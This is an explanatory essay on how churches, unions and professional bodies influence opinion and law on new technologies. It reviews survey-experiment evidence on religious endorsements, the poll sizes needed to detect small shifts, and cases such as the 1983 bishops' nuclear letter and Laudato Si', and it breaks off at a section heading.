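# How Churches, Unions and Professional Bodies Change Public Opinion and Law on New Technologies

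## What these institutions are and how their influence can be measured

Over the past half-century, churches, trade unions and professional bodies have taken public positions on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), embryonic stem cell research, human cloning and genetically modified (GM) food, and they now do so on artificial intelligence (AI). Campaigners value their support because it seems to win over voters. These include campaigners for AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. It is hard to establish how many voters this support wins over. A bishops' letter, for example, can change a law without changing public opinion, or shift opinion by too little for an ordinary poll to detect.

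### Three kinds of institution

A mass moral institution is a body with many members or wide public trust that claims to speak on right and wrong. Churches are the clearest example. They influence members through doctrine, which members accept as true and in some matters binding, and through weekly meetings. Gallup's *Americans' Religious Engagement Holds at Lower Levels* reports that 31% of American adults attended religious services weekly or nearly weekly in 2025. No union or medical association gathers anywhere near that share of a country's people to hear a speaker.

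A trade union bargains with employers over its members' pay and conditions. Members pay dues, and the union also represents them in disciplinary meetings with managers. Members therefore have a practical reason to listen to union officials, and colleagues do much of the persuading. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 10.0% of US wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 2025, half the rate of 1983. The rate was 32.9% in the public sector and 5.9% in the private sector, so a union campaign about technology will reach many teachers but hardly anyone in professional and technical firms, where 1.3% of workers are members.

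Professional bodies, such as medical associations, engineering institutions and academies of science, have even fewer members, and their standing with the public comes from expertise. Some also have a say in licensing rules, which determine who may practise medicine or sign off a bridge. This lets them change conduct directly. A doctor who breaks an ethical rule on embryos, for example, may lose the right to work, whatever the public thinks of the rule.

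### The four technologies

In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs with sperm in a laboratory and place an embryo in the womb. The first baby conceived this way was born in England in 1978. The Catholic Church objects that the procedure separates conception from sex between husband and wife, and critics in several churches object to clinics freezing or discarding unused embryos.

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about five days old and can grow into any tissue of the body, so researchers hope to use them against diseases such as Parkinson's. Taking the cells normally destroys the embryo. Anyone who believes that human life has full moral worth from conception will regard that as killing one person to help another.

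To clone a human being, scientists would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell, producing an embryo with nearly the same genes as the donor of that cell. Human cloning became a public question after the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly in 1996. Objectors say that bringing such an embryo to birth would make a child into a product built to someone else's specification. Cloning for research would stop at the embryo, which would be a source of stem cells, and objectors say this would create a life in order to destroy it.

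GM food comes from plants or animals whose DNA scientists have altered directly, for instance to make maize resist insects. It does not raise the issue of harm to human embryos. Some religious critics say that people who move genes between species overstep their place in creation, while secular critics focus on fairness, such as who bears the risk and who owns the seed.

### From a statement to a law

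In the usual account of influence, an institution first issues an endorsement, a public statement that it supports or opposes a policy. Some people who hear of it change their view, often because the endorsement gives them a cue, information about where a group stands that they can use as a shortcut. The issue's salience, the weight people give it when they form opinions or vote, increases. Lawmakers then respond because they expect voters to reward or punish them.

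People often do not hear the statements these institutions make. In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (a letter of formal teaching) on the environment, to worldwide news coverage. A month later 40% of American Catholics and 31% of all adults had heard of it, according to the AP-NORC Center's *Speaking Out on Global Warming* (2015), a gap too small for that poll to distinguish from chance. At most 15% of American Catholics had heard about it at a service that month, since only 37% of those who knew of the encyclical and had attended one heard about it there. The pope toured the United States in September, and in October the AP-NORC Center (2015) found that half of Catholics still had not heard his message on warming. A year after publication, the research blog Nineteen Sixty-four (2016) reported that 28% of adults recalled the encyclical.

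Clergy also choose their subjects. Pew Research Center's *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (2026) reports that two-thirds of surveyed people who attend services at least monthly had heard their clergy speak about at least one of seven political or social issues in recent months. Of these attenders, 49% of Catholics had heard about abortion and 28% about the environment, compared with 43% and 13% of white evangelicals. Clergy have to fit any discussion of a new technology in among the subjects they already speak about.

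An institution can also influence law without first persuading the public. In her 2016 article *Weapons of the Meek*, the political scientist Anna Grzymała-Busse argues that churches gain most from institutional access, meaning a direct part in writing laws, vetting officials and even running sectors of the state. She argues that only churches the public sees as defenders of the national interest obtain this access, and that open alliances with parties carry greater risks and disadvantages. American opinion supports her view of the risk. In *How Americans Feel About Religion's Influence in Government and Public Life*, Rotolo and Smith (2026) report that 55% of adults view religion's role in society positively, but 79% say churches should not endorse candidates and two-thirds want them to keep out of day-to-day politics. When a church has worked through ministries and committees, unchanged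 public opinion is not evidence that it failed.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

Randomised survey experiments give the strongest evidence of causation. Researchers randomly assign respondents to two groups, show one an endorsement and the other nothing or an unrelated text, and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every other way, so the difference between their mean answers, called the average treatment effect, estimates the effect of the text. But everyone in the first group sees the endorsement, and not everyone would see it outside the experiment. Researchers also usually ask their question within minutes, before respondents have heard counterarguments, and reading one statement is a poor substitute for twenty years of sermons or union meetings.

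Political scientists rely heavily on survey experiments. In *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026) classified 91,632 articles published between 2003 and 2023 and identified the design-based studies, which infer cause from how people came to be exposed to something and state their assumptions openly. Survey experiments made up 44% of these studies in 2023. Researchers therefore know a good deal about how a statement affects people who read it, but much less about the other steps by which institutions change public opinion and law.

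Surveys taken before and after a real statement measure its influence under more realistic conditions. The best are panel surveys, which interview the same people each time and so measure individual change. However, other events between the interviews can also change people's opinions. Polls taken before and after the papal encyclical *Laudato Si'* show this problem, although they drew a new sample each time. Belief that global warming is happening rose 9 percentage points among people who had heard of the encyclical, from 63% in March 2015 to 72% in July, but it also rose 6 points among people who had never heard of it. Much of the gain may therefore have had other causes.

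The standard remedy, which economists call difference-in-differences, is to subtract the change among the unexposed from the change among the exposed. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Here the result is 3 points, which is well within sampling error because the group that had heard included only 322 people. Even the 6-point rise is doubtful, because the March questionnaire included a definition of global warming and the July one did not. The pollsters also could not know what the July respondents had believed in March, which a panel survey would have recorded.

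Comparisons of members with non-members are easy to make and common, but they provide the weakest evidence of an institution's influence. Pay comparisons have a similar problem. Full-time union members had median earnings of $1,404 a week in 2025, against $1,174 for non-union workers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that the gap also reflects differences in occupation, industry, age, firm size and region. Gaps in opinion between members and non-members may also reflect such differences.

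Comparisons of laws across states or countries provide evidence on whether public opinion changes law and whether institutions influence law without changing public opinion. *Nations under God* (Grzymała-Busse, 2015) compares six countries (Ireland and Italy, Poland and Croatia, the United States and Canada) that have similar religious profiles but different policies on matters including abortion and stem cell research. Similar levels of belief cannot by themselves explain different laws, so the comparison points to how churches deal with the state as a possible explanation. However, the six countries differ in many other ways, so the case for any one explanation depends on historical detail, such as who drafted the bill, who met whom, and in what order.

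### Why churchgoers differ from other people

Suppose a poll finds that 60% of weekly churchgoers and 30% of everyone else oppose embryo research. The church may not have caused this 30-point gap, which would also appear if people had chosen their church because it suited opinions they already held.

Michele Margolis, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, has shown that Americans do choose this way. Using surveys that followed the same voters over decades, she found that Republicans tended to become more religious once they had young children and Democrats did not, Christianity Today (2019) reported. Black Democrats do return to religion, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Americans' Politics Drives Their Religious Views*. Margolis attributes the pattern to timing. Party loyalty settles in adolescence and early adulthood, when many people drift away from religion.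 They decide again which church to attend, if any, when they marry and have children, and by then, she told the university magazine Omnia, nobody wants to "spend their Sunday hearing messages that they disagree with". Part of the apparent influence of religion on politics is therefore people joining or leaving churches because of their politics.

Shared beliefs can produce the same gap even when people don't sort by party. A woman whose parents taught her that life begins at conception may attend Mass and oppose stem cell research, and she would oppose it even if her bishop had never mentioned it.

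Members can also influence their clergy. Pastors in Alabama told Margolis that members had pushed back after sermons, and pastors who can lose their congregations have reason to listen. Christian Today's *Are white evangelical pastors at odds with their congregants?* describes a survey of religious leaders in 2018 and 2019, which found that white evangelical clergy largely agreed with their congregations. This would be expected if the clergy persuaded the members, but also if the members chose the clergy. Disagreement is more informative. In the same survey, 53% of mainline Protestant clergy and 52% of Catholic priests called themselves more liberal than their congregations. Researchers have recorded this gap for decades, and it should have narrowed if preaching readily changed members' views.

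Researchers usually adjust for age, education and party, but this works only for measured traits. It is also hard to know whether to adjust for party, because leaving it out overstates the church's effect if party loyalty came first, while including it hides part of that effect if the church shaped the loyalty.

### Reach, and the size of change a poll can find

Even a clean measure of change has to be fine enough to catch the change that is likely. Suppose that a fifth of adults belong to a church, about the Catholic share of the United States in Gallup's 2025 figures. Suppose that half of them hear its statement and that those who hear it move by 2 points, which is generous, since pooled experiments put the average effect of a religious leader's endorsement nearer 1 point. Then national opinion moves by

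0.20 × 0.50 × 2 points = 0.2 points.

In the United States that is roughly half a million adults, enough to decide a very close referendum but far too few for a poll to detect.

How large a survey would need to be depends on its statistical power, the probability that it will register a change that is really there. Researchers conventionally ask for 80%. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Political Science Research is Greatly Underpowered*, give the working rule: the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from the luck of the draw, must be smaller than the true effect divided by 2.8. (The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold of significance, and 0.84, for 80% power.) When two separate surveys each question n people and opinion stands near 50%, the standard error of the change between them is √(0.5 ÷ n). To detect a change of 1 point,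 or 0.01, the rule gives

n = 0.5 × (2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 39,200.

So each survey needs roughly 39,000 respondents. Halving the change quadruples the number.

| True change in opinion | Respondents needed in each survey |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 980,000 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 6.3 points | 1,000 |

These figures assume pure random samples. Weighting makes real polls less precise, and the July 2015 poll on the encyclical, with 1,030 respondents, had the precision of a random sample about half that size. Even if the surveys covered only church members, whose average opinion moves by 1 point in the example, each would need 39,000 respondents. A panel, which interviews the same people twice, needs fewer because most people give much the same answer both times. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.8, about 7,800 people are enough.

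Two polls of 1,000 people have about a 7% chance of detecting a true 1-point change in opinion, barely more than their 5% chance of detecting a change when there was none. If they show no movement after a church or union makes a statement, the true change could still be anything from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 4. The polls would therefore show only that the statement had no large, immediate effect on national opinion.

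Academic findings of "no effect" often show only that the test was too weak to detect one. Arel-Bundock and colleagues collected more than 16,000 statistical tests from political science and estimated that the median test had about 10% power, or a 10% chance of detecting a real effect. Weak tests also mislead in the other direction, because a small study usually needs luck to produce a significant result. The significant results in their collection were typically about three times too large or had the wrong sign. A report that one encyclical moved public opinion by 8 points, based on two small polls, is as doubtful as a report that it did nothing.

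## What one statement does to the people who read it

Since 2010, researchers have run dozens of survey experiments with religious messages. The results apply to unions and professional bodies only if people respond to their statements in a similar way.

### Two accounts of why an endorsement might work

In the identity account, people learn from an endorsement what a group wants, then move toward the positions of groups they belong to or like and away from those of groups they dislike. When Pope Francis called for more aid to migrants, Catholics and people who feel close to Catholics should have become more supportive of the idea, and people hostile to the Church less supportive. If both reactions are strong, an endorsement can change many people's views without changing average opinion.

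In the inference account, people use the endorsement to guess what a policy contains. Sarkar and Coppock (2026), in *The Effects of Religious Messages and Endorsements on Political Attitudes*, give the example of a mainline Protestant pastor (from one of the older, generally more liberal denominations) who supports a bill on reproductive rights. People of any faith or none might conclude that the bill is moderate, even if they have a low opinion of the pastor's church. They would then like the bill more or less depending on whether they wanted a moderate one.

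The identity account therefore predicts that members will respond more than non-members. The inference account's prediction is less definite because it depends on how much people learn from the endorsement. If they learn only that a bill is decent from a pastor's support, everyone should move the same way by a similar amount, but a more informative endorsement could divide them by ideology. Equal responses from members and non-members would count against the identity account without proving the inference account. Sarkar and Coppock say that none of the experiments they pooled can separate the two.

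Some evidence supports the negative half of the identity account. Adkins, Layman and colleagues (2013), in *Religious Group Cues and Citizen Policy Attitudes in the United States*, told respondents that two religious groups took opposite sides on an issue, such as workplace protection for gay people or government health insurance. The cues mainly affected opinions on cultural issues and people who paid little attention to politics. They also affected Democrats, liberals and people without a religion, mostly pushing them away from the religious leaders' position, especially when the leaders were evangelical.

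Both accounts fit a common model of how people answer survey questions, in which respondents average the considerations that come to mind and give more weight to the more salient ones. A statement can add a consideration or make an existing one more salient. Religious statements might do this unusually well because they concern rewards or punishments beyond this life and because worldly evidence can rarely refute them.

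### Fifty-eight estimates of the same kind

Sarkar and Coppock tested whether religious statements have this advantage. They collected 43 studies from 26 papers. Each study randomly assigned people to a religious message aimed at a particular political attitude or to a comparison group with no religious message, then measured that attitude. Because many of the papers used different statistical models and published only some of the comparisons their data allowed, Sarkar and Coppock obtained the original datasets, put every answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and ran the same type of regression on each dataset. This produced 58 treatment-outcome pairs. Including comparisons between subgroups, 31% of their estimates had not appeared in the original papers.

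A point here is one hundredth of the answer scale. On a question with five options, from strongly oppose to strongly support, the average rises by one point if four in every hundred people move up one option.

They then averaged the estimates with a random-effects model. It assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, and it estimates the mean and standard deviation of those effects.

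| Comparison | Estimates | Average effect, in points (standard error) | Spread of true effects | Significantly positive | Significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious message against no message or an unrelated one | 36 | 1.2 (0.8) | 3.6 | 8 | 1 |
| Religious message against a similar secular message | 14 | 0.9 (1.0) | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Religious leader's endorsement against the same position without one | 8 | 1.0 (1.3) | 2.8 | 2 | 0 |

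All three averages are about 1 point with a standard error of about 1, so none is reliably different from zero. The spreads are about 4, 2 and 3 points. The first comparison measures the whole effect of a religious message, while the second measures only the effect of its being religious. For instance, Severson and Coleman (2015) told some Americans that they must protect the environment because the world is God's creation, and others that they must protect it because they share the world with all other life. Among these 105 people, the religious version did 1 point worse, with a standard error of 5. The third comparison is closest to a bishops' letter, but it rests on only eight estimates. The average effect of an endorsement could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5.

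Only 12 of the 58 estimates are positive and statistically significant, yet 64% of the original papers' abstracts report a positive effect, so journals may favor positive results. Sarkar and Coppock ran several checks in their online appendix and found no evidence of publication bias. If small studies were published only when they found large effects, the imprecise estimates would be larger on average than the precise ones, but they are not reliably larger. A model that corrects for the selective publication of significant results lowers the three averages to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 points. But the model's estimates are too imprecise to rule out strong selection, and if there was any, the true averages are probably below 1 point.

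They also reviewed 21 studies that they could not include, and judged ten consistent with their results, two inconsistent and the rest not comparable. The oldest, by McKeown and Carlson (1987), gave students at an evangelical and a Catholic college an endorsement by Catholic bishops, one by the preacher Billy Graham, or none, and found no significant differences. In one of the two inconsistent studies, a man in Afghanistan asked passers-by for alms, and the share who gave was 38 points higher when he dressed as a cleric than when he wore ordinary clothes. But giving money to someone in person is quite different from stating an opinion on a policy.

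This review is a weaker check than it appears from the count, because Sarkar and Coppock treat both zero and positive effects as consistent with their averages, so few studies could fail. They even count a Lebanese study of online hate speech as consistent, although only a message endorsed by a religious leader worked in that study and they note that the finding contrasts with their average for endorsements. The four studies that would have qualified if their data had been available are more useful, and none contradicts the pooled results.

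### Members and the devout

Members of the religious group did not respond more than other people. Sarkar and Coppock could compare members with non-members in 22 cases and found a significant difference in two, but neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They also compared more and less religious members in 44 cases and found one significant difference. Three significant differences in 66 comparisons is about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold if membership and devotion made no difference.

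Endorsements seem, if anything, to have moved the more religious members 2.7 points less than the others (standard error 1.4). Adida and colleagues (2023), for example, told 1,130 white evangelicals that the government recommended masks against COVID-19, and told some of them that the evangelical leader Franklin Graham agreed. Graham's endorsement raised the importance people attached to masks by 3 points overall, 2 points among regular churchgoers and 5 among the others. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size between the two groups.

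These findings count against a strong version of the identity account, in which members move toward the institution's position and outsiders move away from it, but they do not rule out a moderate version. Only five of the endorsement studies surveyed both members and non-members. The estimated difference between the two groups' responses is 0.9 points, with a standard error of 2.5, so members could plausibly respond anywhere from 4 points less than non-members to 6 points more.

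### Why some messages work and others do not

The effect of a religious message ranged from −14 points in one study to +31 in another, and much of this variation is not due to sampling error. Messages moved opinion by about 10 points in Nigeria, where a Muslim or Catholic cleric asked people to take back former fighters of the armed group Boko Haram, and by 11 in India, where a Hindu message opposed sectarian blame. Sarkar and Coppock say they do not know why such messages worked when most did not.

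The researchers tested three explanations after seeing the results. Messages that resembled real religious communication moved opinion 3.4 points more than short, artificial ones, with a standard error of 1.5. Messages promoting tolerance, for example of refugees or former combatants, moved it 4.1 points more than others, but the difference narrowly missed significance. Messages that stuck closely to religious reasons did no better than the rest. The first result is the most interesting, because the texts in most survey experiments are much less substantial than a sermon. But it is weak evidence, because the researchers already knew which messages had worked when they classified them.

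Results can differ even within one country on one subject. In Tanzania, Rahmani and colleagues gave people a Muslim cleric's statement that women may hold political office. It had no detectable effect in three samples, of 209, 1,931 and 804 people. A cleric's statement that men should lead moved a fourth sample, of 792 people, 10 points toward that view. The shift was 13 points among Muslims and about zero among others, as the identity account predicts.

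### What a new study should expect

The pooled results allow a rough forecast for the next religious message that someone tests. If true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 point and a spread of 4, then 95% of them lie within

1 ± 1.96 × 4 points, or roughly −7 to +9.

On the same assumptions, about 40% of messages would push opinion the wrong way, and about one in six would move it more than 5 points in the intended direction. Endorsements have a spread of 3 points, so their effects would fall in a narrower range, from about −5 to +7 points. The forecast is rough because the spread is uncertain. For messages, the spread is estimated at 3.6 points, with a standard error of 2.3.

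A study's result will vary more than the true effect does, because it includes sampling error. With 1,000 people in each group and opinion near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points, and the range of results widens to between −8 and +10 points. With 100 people in each group, it is −15 to +17. A rise of 8 points or a fall of 5 in a single experiment is therefore quite ordinary, and a campaigner can learn little from it about what the next statement will do.

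### Immigration, the environment and assisted dying

One of the most optimistic studies is about immigration. *For You Were Strangers in the Land of Egypt* (Wallsten and Nteta, 2016) surveyed Americans during the 2012 election year. Some respondents read what looked like a newspaper article, with a photograph, about a church leader who told Congress that immigration was a humanitarian issue and quoted Leviticus on loving the foreigner. The article named one of six churches, and its text was otherwise identical. All respondents then said how far they supported a bill allowing illegal immigrants to become citizens if they met certain requirements. Wallsten and Nteta concluded that Methodist, Southern Baptist and Evangelical Lutheran leaders had persuaded members of their own denominations.

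The sample for each church was tiny. Sarkar and Coppock re-estimated the six effects on the citizenship question:

| Church named in the article | Respondents | Effect, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Methodist | 50 | +31 | 10 |
| Southern Baptist | 36 | +28 | 12 |
| Black churches | 7 | +4 | 18 |
| Catholic | 175 | 0 | 6 |
| Evangelical Lutheran | 44 | −4 | 12 |
| Latter-day Saints | 14 | −11 | 20 |

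Lutheran and Catholic leaders had no detectable effect on this question, and the Catholic group was by far the largest. The Methodist estimate of 31 points is the highest in the whole collection, but it comes from 50 people, and the other experiments make an effect that large very unlikely. Averaging it with the pooled estimate, weighted by precision, gives a best guess of about 5 points for the Methodists. The same kind of average across the six churches is a rise of about 8 points with a standard error of 4, so the study offers some support for clergy influence, though much less than its largest estimates imply.

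Pew Research Center ran a bigger experiment on the environment, described in Alper (2022), *Does mentioning religious leaders’ support for environmental protection influence respondents’ answers*. The researchers divided more than 3,000 American adults into three groups. One group read that many religious leaders, including Pope Francis and leaders in the National Association of Evangelicals and the National Council of Churches, had said that humanity has a moral and religious obligation to do less harm to the environment. A second read that environmental scientists had called for less harm. The third read nothing beforehand. All three groups then said how much harm they thought humans were causing and how much people should sacrifice for future generations.

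The share of people who said humans were doing at least "quite a bit" of harm was 1 point lower among those who read the religious statement and 3 points higher among those who read the scientists' statement. Neither difference was statistically significant, and neither statement significantly changed answers about sacrifice. With about 1,000 people in each group, the religious statement's true effect on the harm question could be anywhere from about −5 to +3 points.

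Catholics who read either statement became more likely to say humans were causing harm. White evangelicals who read the religious one became 10 points less likely to say so, although the statement named their own association. The identity account could explain this if they reacted to the pope's name, and the inference account could explain it if they took the statement as a sign of liberal policy. But both accounts could also have explained the opposite result, so this one gives them little support. The evangelical result could also be due to chance, because it was significant only at the 85% level. Even if no group had really changed its views, a comparison of five religious groups would find at least one such gap more than half the time.

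Neither experiment deals with medicine or biotechnology, and almost none of the others do. The three lists of studies that Sarkar and Coppock pooled cover immigration, refugees, redistribution, climate change, corruption, violence, foreign aid, child marriage, same-sex marriage and women in politics. The topics closest to medicine are COVID-19 precautions and universal health care. No study concerns IVF, stem cells, cloning, GM food or AI. About half tested Christian messages in the United States, and none took place in Europe, where many of the churches' disputes over embryo law have occurred.

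An experiment by Kettell and Djupe (2020) on assisted dying in Britain comes closer, because it too concerns whether a person may end a human life for medical reasons. But Sarkar and Coppock group it with experiments on election candidates, which vary things such as a politician's faith or use of religious appeals and ask voters what they think of the politician. It therefore doesn't estimate how a church's endorsement affects support for a law. Overall, differences between religious groups are larger in the candidate experiments than in those on policy. Voters may find it easier to judge whether a politician is one of their own than to decide what their church's view implies for a bill.

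The missing studies could have found effects above or below the average. Most people know little about cloning embryos for research, so they could learn a good deal about what such a policy involves from an endorsement. Adkins and colleagues also found that cues had the strongest effects on cultural issues and among less politically aware people. But most people already know where the Catholic Church stands on embryos, so another bishops' letter would give them nothing new to infer. The forecast of −7 to +9 points is the best available guess for these subjects, but it is based on the assumption that they resemble immigration and climate change.

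### The case for stronger influence

Two earlier reviews of these experiments were more favourable about clergy influence. Djupe and Smith (2019), in *Experimentation in the Study of Religion and Politics*, concluded that a large body of research shows religious leaders affecting opinion on many issues, though clergy do not always have as much influence as they could. On immigration, they thought clergy could change the views of members of their own denomination, and that the size of the effect depended on how religious those members were. McClendon (2019) argued that religious messages work best on people who already firmly hold the beliefs in the message, because a short text reminds them of many familiar arguments.

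The reviewers and Sarkar and Coppock agree that the effect of religious messages varies between settings, sometimes changing minds and often not, but they disagree about which individuals respond. Sarkar and Coppock attribute the disagreement partly to the scope of the reviews, each of which covered more than thirty kinds of effect, many examined by only one or two studies. They also blame selective reporting, because researchers publish only some of their comparisons and reviewers then choose among those. Each review cited only ten of the 43 studies, although some of the others appeared too late to be included.

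This reply is persuasive about membership and churchgoing, but less so about McClendon's argument, which concerns particular beliefs. Sarkar and Coppock had to sort people by attendance or by how important they said religion was, because few studies had measured anything finer. They acknowledge that affiliation is a blunt measure. A weekly churchgoer may never have thought about whether scripture requires care for the environment. To test McClendon's claim properly, researchers would have to ask people about the relevant belief before showing them the message.

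Djupe has since become more doubtful about persuasion. In *The Religious Communication Approach and Political Behavior* (2022), he and Jacob Neiheisel wrote that clergy "do not generally appear to have the power of persuasion" on political matters. They attribute religion's influence instead to what people hear in their own congregations and what happens there afterwards.

### What a single reading leaves out

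A survey experiment omits repetition. McClendon and Riedl (2021), in *Using Sermons to Study Religions' Influence on Political Behavior*, point out that listening to sermons is a regular part of religious life in many faiths. If each sermon shifts a listener's opinion slightly and the effect lasts, fifty sermons in a year could have far more influence than one paragraph on a screen. They could have very little if the effect fades within days or if listeners have already absorbed their pastor's views. Experiments with one reading cannot distinguish these possibilities.

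Researchers have occasionally assigned people at random to longer religious teaching. Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2020) assigned poor households in the Philippines to an evangelical programme of theology and values. Six months after it ended, participants were more religious and had higher incomes, but the study did not measure opinions on policy. In Zambia, Sperber, McClendon and Kaaba (2022) compared two religious workshops for young people. Participants in the one that stressed the power of faith were 7 points more willing to protest than those in the one that stressed the common good. Every group attended a workshop, so the study did not measure the effect of religious teaching compared with none.

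The speaker also matters. Respondents in most of these experiments read the words of a distant leader, while churchgoers mostly hear from a pastor they know. Djupe and Neiheisel note that experiments on religious leaders often give different results from studies of actual congregations, where the history between clergy and members may outweigh any one argument. They say influence depends heavily on credibility and salience. Credibility also mattered in an Israeli experiment by Freedman and Ben-Nun Bloom (2019), where rabbis who called for peace with the Palestinians won the most support when they had both religious and political standing.

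A pastor may also leave out the national leader's message altogether, a possibility that an experiment misses when it shows people the statement directly. *Politics and Preaching: How Religious Elites Justify Addressing or Avoiding Political Topics* draws on interviews with 94 congregational leaders, who gave both theological and practical reasons for raising political subjects in sermons or avoiding them. Some gave the same reason for speaking that others gave for keeping silent.

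As organisations, congregations can also bring members to meetings and into campaigns, which a text on a screen cannot do. In *Religious Communication and Political Behavior* (2022), Djupe and Neiheisel report that highly active congregations routinely offer their members political engagement. But they warn against assuming that churches create much of their members' capacity for it. Congregations tend to choose leaders who already have the skills, so the skills people gain there are often redundant.

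Members can also leave in response to a statement, which a ten-minute survey cannot capture. Djupe and Neiheisel followed Americans from 2006 to 2012, when many were changing their views on same-sex marriage. Conservatives who had become more favourable to it, and liberals who had become less so, were more likely to leave the congregation they had attended in 2006. Such disagreement can go unnoticed until a sermon, a denominational dispute or a campaign draws attention to it. A church that takes a public position may therefore become more united because some members who disagreed have left, and a later poll of its members would overstate how persuasive the statement was.

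## When a church's position conflicts with party loyalty

Researchers have rarely surveyed people both before and after a church took a position on a dangerous technology. The two statements whose effects were best measured this way, both outside biotechnology, are the American Catholic bishops' 1983 letter on nuclear arms and *Laudato Si'*, the 2015 encyclical in which Pope Francis called for rapid cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. Both put some Catholics under cross-pressure, meaning that their church and their party took conflicting positions.

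### The bishops' letter on nuclear arms

The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *The Challenge of Peace* (1983) opposed the arms race and called for cuts in nuclear and conventional arsenals. President Ronald Reagan, a Republican, was expanding the armed forces at the time, and the White House picked a Catholic writer to prepare a polite rebuttal, according to U.S. Catholic's *Bombs away* (1988).

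The bishops had no survey of their own to show whether the letter worked. Wald (1992), in *Religious Elites and Public Opinion*, instead used the General Social Survey, which asked a new sample of Americans the same questions in most years. One question covered spending on "the military, armaments and defense", which is broader than nuclear weapons. Wald found that Catholics turned sharply but briefly against military spending. Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist, had earlier reported from the same survey that Catholic opposition to weapons spending rose by 20% between 1983 and 1984.

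Greeley's figure is based on few people, because the survey's designers tested new wordings in 1984 and asked only a third of the sample the old question. With about 1,500 interviews a year, a quarter of them with Catholics, he was comparing roughly 375 Catholics in 1983 with 125 in 1984. The standard error of the change is therefore about 5 points. If the 20% means percentage points, the rise is about four times its standard error, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

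Wald added another third of the 1984 sample, who had heard a slightly different wording but gave the same pattern of answers, and his percentages barely differed from Greeley's. He also found that Catholics' views on spending in other areas stayed much the same, so a general move to the left does not explain the change. Kenski and Lockwood found a significant gap between Catholics and Protestants only on the old wording and concluded that the two groups differed little. Wald replied that the old question was more precise. The dispute casts more doubt on the size of the change than on whether it happened, since a real gap could easily fail to reach significance among 125 Catholics.

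The change did not last. In a 1985 Gallup poll, Catholics were 5 points more likely than Protestants to say that the country spent too much on defence, about the same gap as before the letter.

Catholics with strong ties to their church were the most receptive to the letter. Devout Catholics had previously tended to be more nationalistic than other Catholics, so the letter temporarily reversed an old pattern. They may have been more receptive simply because they were more likely to hear of it, although few heard of it from a priest. In the diocese of Richmond, Virginia, only 10% of parishioners learned of the letter from the pulpit. In a 1989 survey, 28% of Catholics had heard their pastor speak about nuclear disarmament, while more than 70% had received guidance from clergy on abortion, homelessness and sexual behaviour. The bishops' conference sent out information but gave parishes no programme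 for discussing it. Before the bishops had finished the letter, a commentator quoted in Time's *Bishops and the Bomb* warned that its long-term effect would be minimal if it ended up in a filing cabinet.

By 1987 only about one Catholic in three had heard of the bishops' letter, so it is hard to see how it could have moved Catholic opinion by 20 points. Part of the explanation may be that far more people knew of it during the publicity of 1983 and later forgot. Wald suggests that others may have absorbed the bishops' ideas without knowing where they came from. Jim Castelli, who wrote a book on the letter, told U.S. Catholic that bishops often take positions most Catholics already hold. Gallup found that between 70% and 84% of Catholics supported a nuclear freeze by both superpowers between 1982 and 1984, while a University of Notre Dame study put the figure at 92% in 1983. Castelli credits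 the letter with the difference. But the Notre Dame study was about parish life, so its respondents may have been more active Catholics than Gallup's.

### Surveys around *Laudato Si'*

American Catholics were already split by party on climate change when Pope Francis published his encyclical on 18 June 2015. Before its release, 62% of Catholic Democrats and 24% of Catholic Republicans believed that human activity was changing the climate. American politicians had rarely contradicted a pope in public, but some Catholic Republicans attacked Francis's message before he published it.

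Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, surveyed 1,381 people by telephone in the week before the encyclical was published and 1,374 in the two weeks after. The sample included 711 extra Catholics so that the researchers could study Catholics separately. They asked whether people had heard of the encyclical (or, before publication, of the plan to issue one), how serious climate change was, what caused it and whether most scientists agreed on it. They combined the last three answers into an index of concern.

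People who had heard of the encyclical were on average no more concerned than others, but they were more divided. Among liberals, those who had heard of it were more concerned than those who had not, while among conservatives they were less concerned. Li and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of −0.11 for this extra division, compared with −0.32 for the effect of political leaning itself, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and about 1 or −1 means a very strong one. Catholics were divided in the same way as everyone else.

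Such a comparison cannot show that the encyclical caused the division, because people are not exposed to news at random. Suppose that it changed nobody's mind, and that half of conservatives firmly reject climate science while the other half have mild doubts. Firm opponents follow the subject more closely, so perhaps 40% of them hear of the encyclical, compared with 20% of the doubters. Firm opponents would then make up 67% of the conservatives who had heard of it and 43% of those who had not, so the first group would look much more hostile even though the encyclical had no effect.

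Li and colleagues tested for this problem with 602 people they had interviewed before and after publication. The 175 who learned of the encyclical between the interviews did not become significantly more divided, and their earlier concern strongly predicted their later concern (coefficient 0.70). But the panel was small. Comparing those 175 people with the 270 who never heard of the encyclical would reliably detect only a shift of at least about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 7 points out of 100 on the question about seriousness. The comparison would have missed an effect as small as the 1-point average in the pooled experiments.

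Landrum, Lull and colleagues (2017) focused on trust in the pope among the same 602 people in *Processing the papal encyclical through perceptual filters*. Knowing of the encyclical did not directly change beliefs about how serious climate change was or how much it would harm the poor, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's encyclical boosted his credibility on climate change, especially among liberals* (2017). But people who knew of it, especially liberals, found the pope more credible on climate change, and those who found him more credible agreed more with his message. Landrum and colleagues therefore describe an indirect effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who are worried about the climate may come to trust a pope who shares their worry.

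### Catholics who go to church every week

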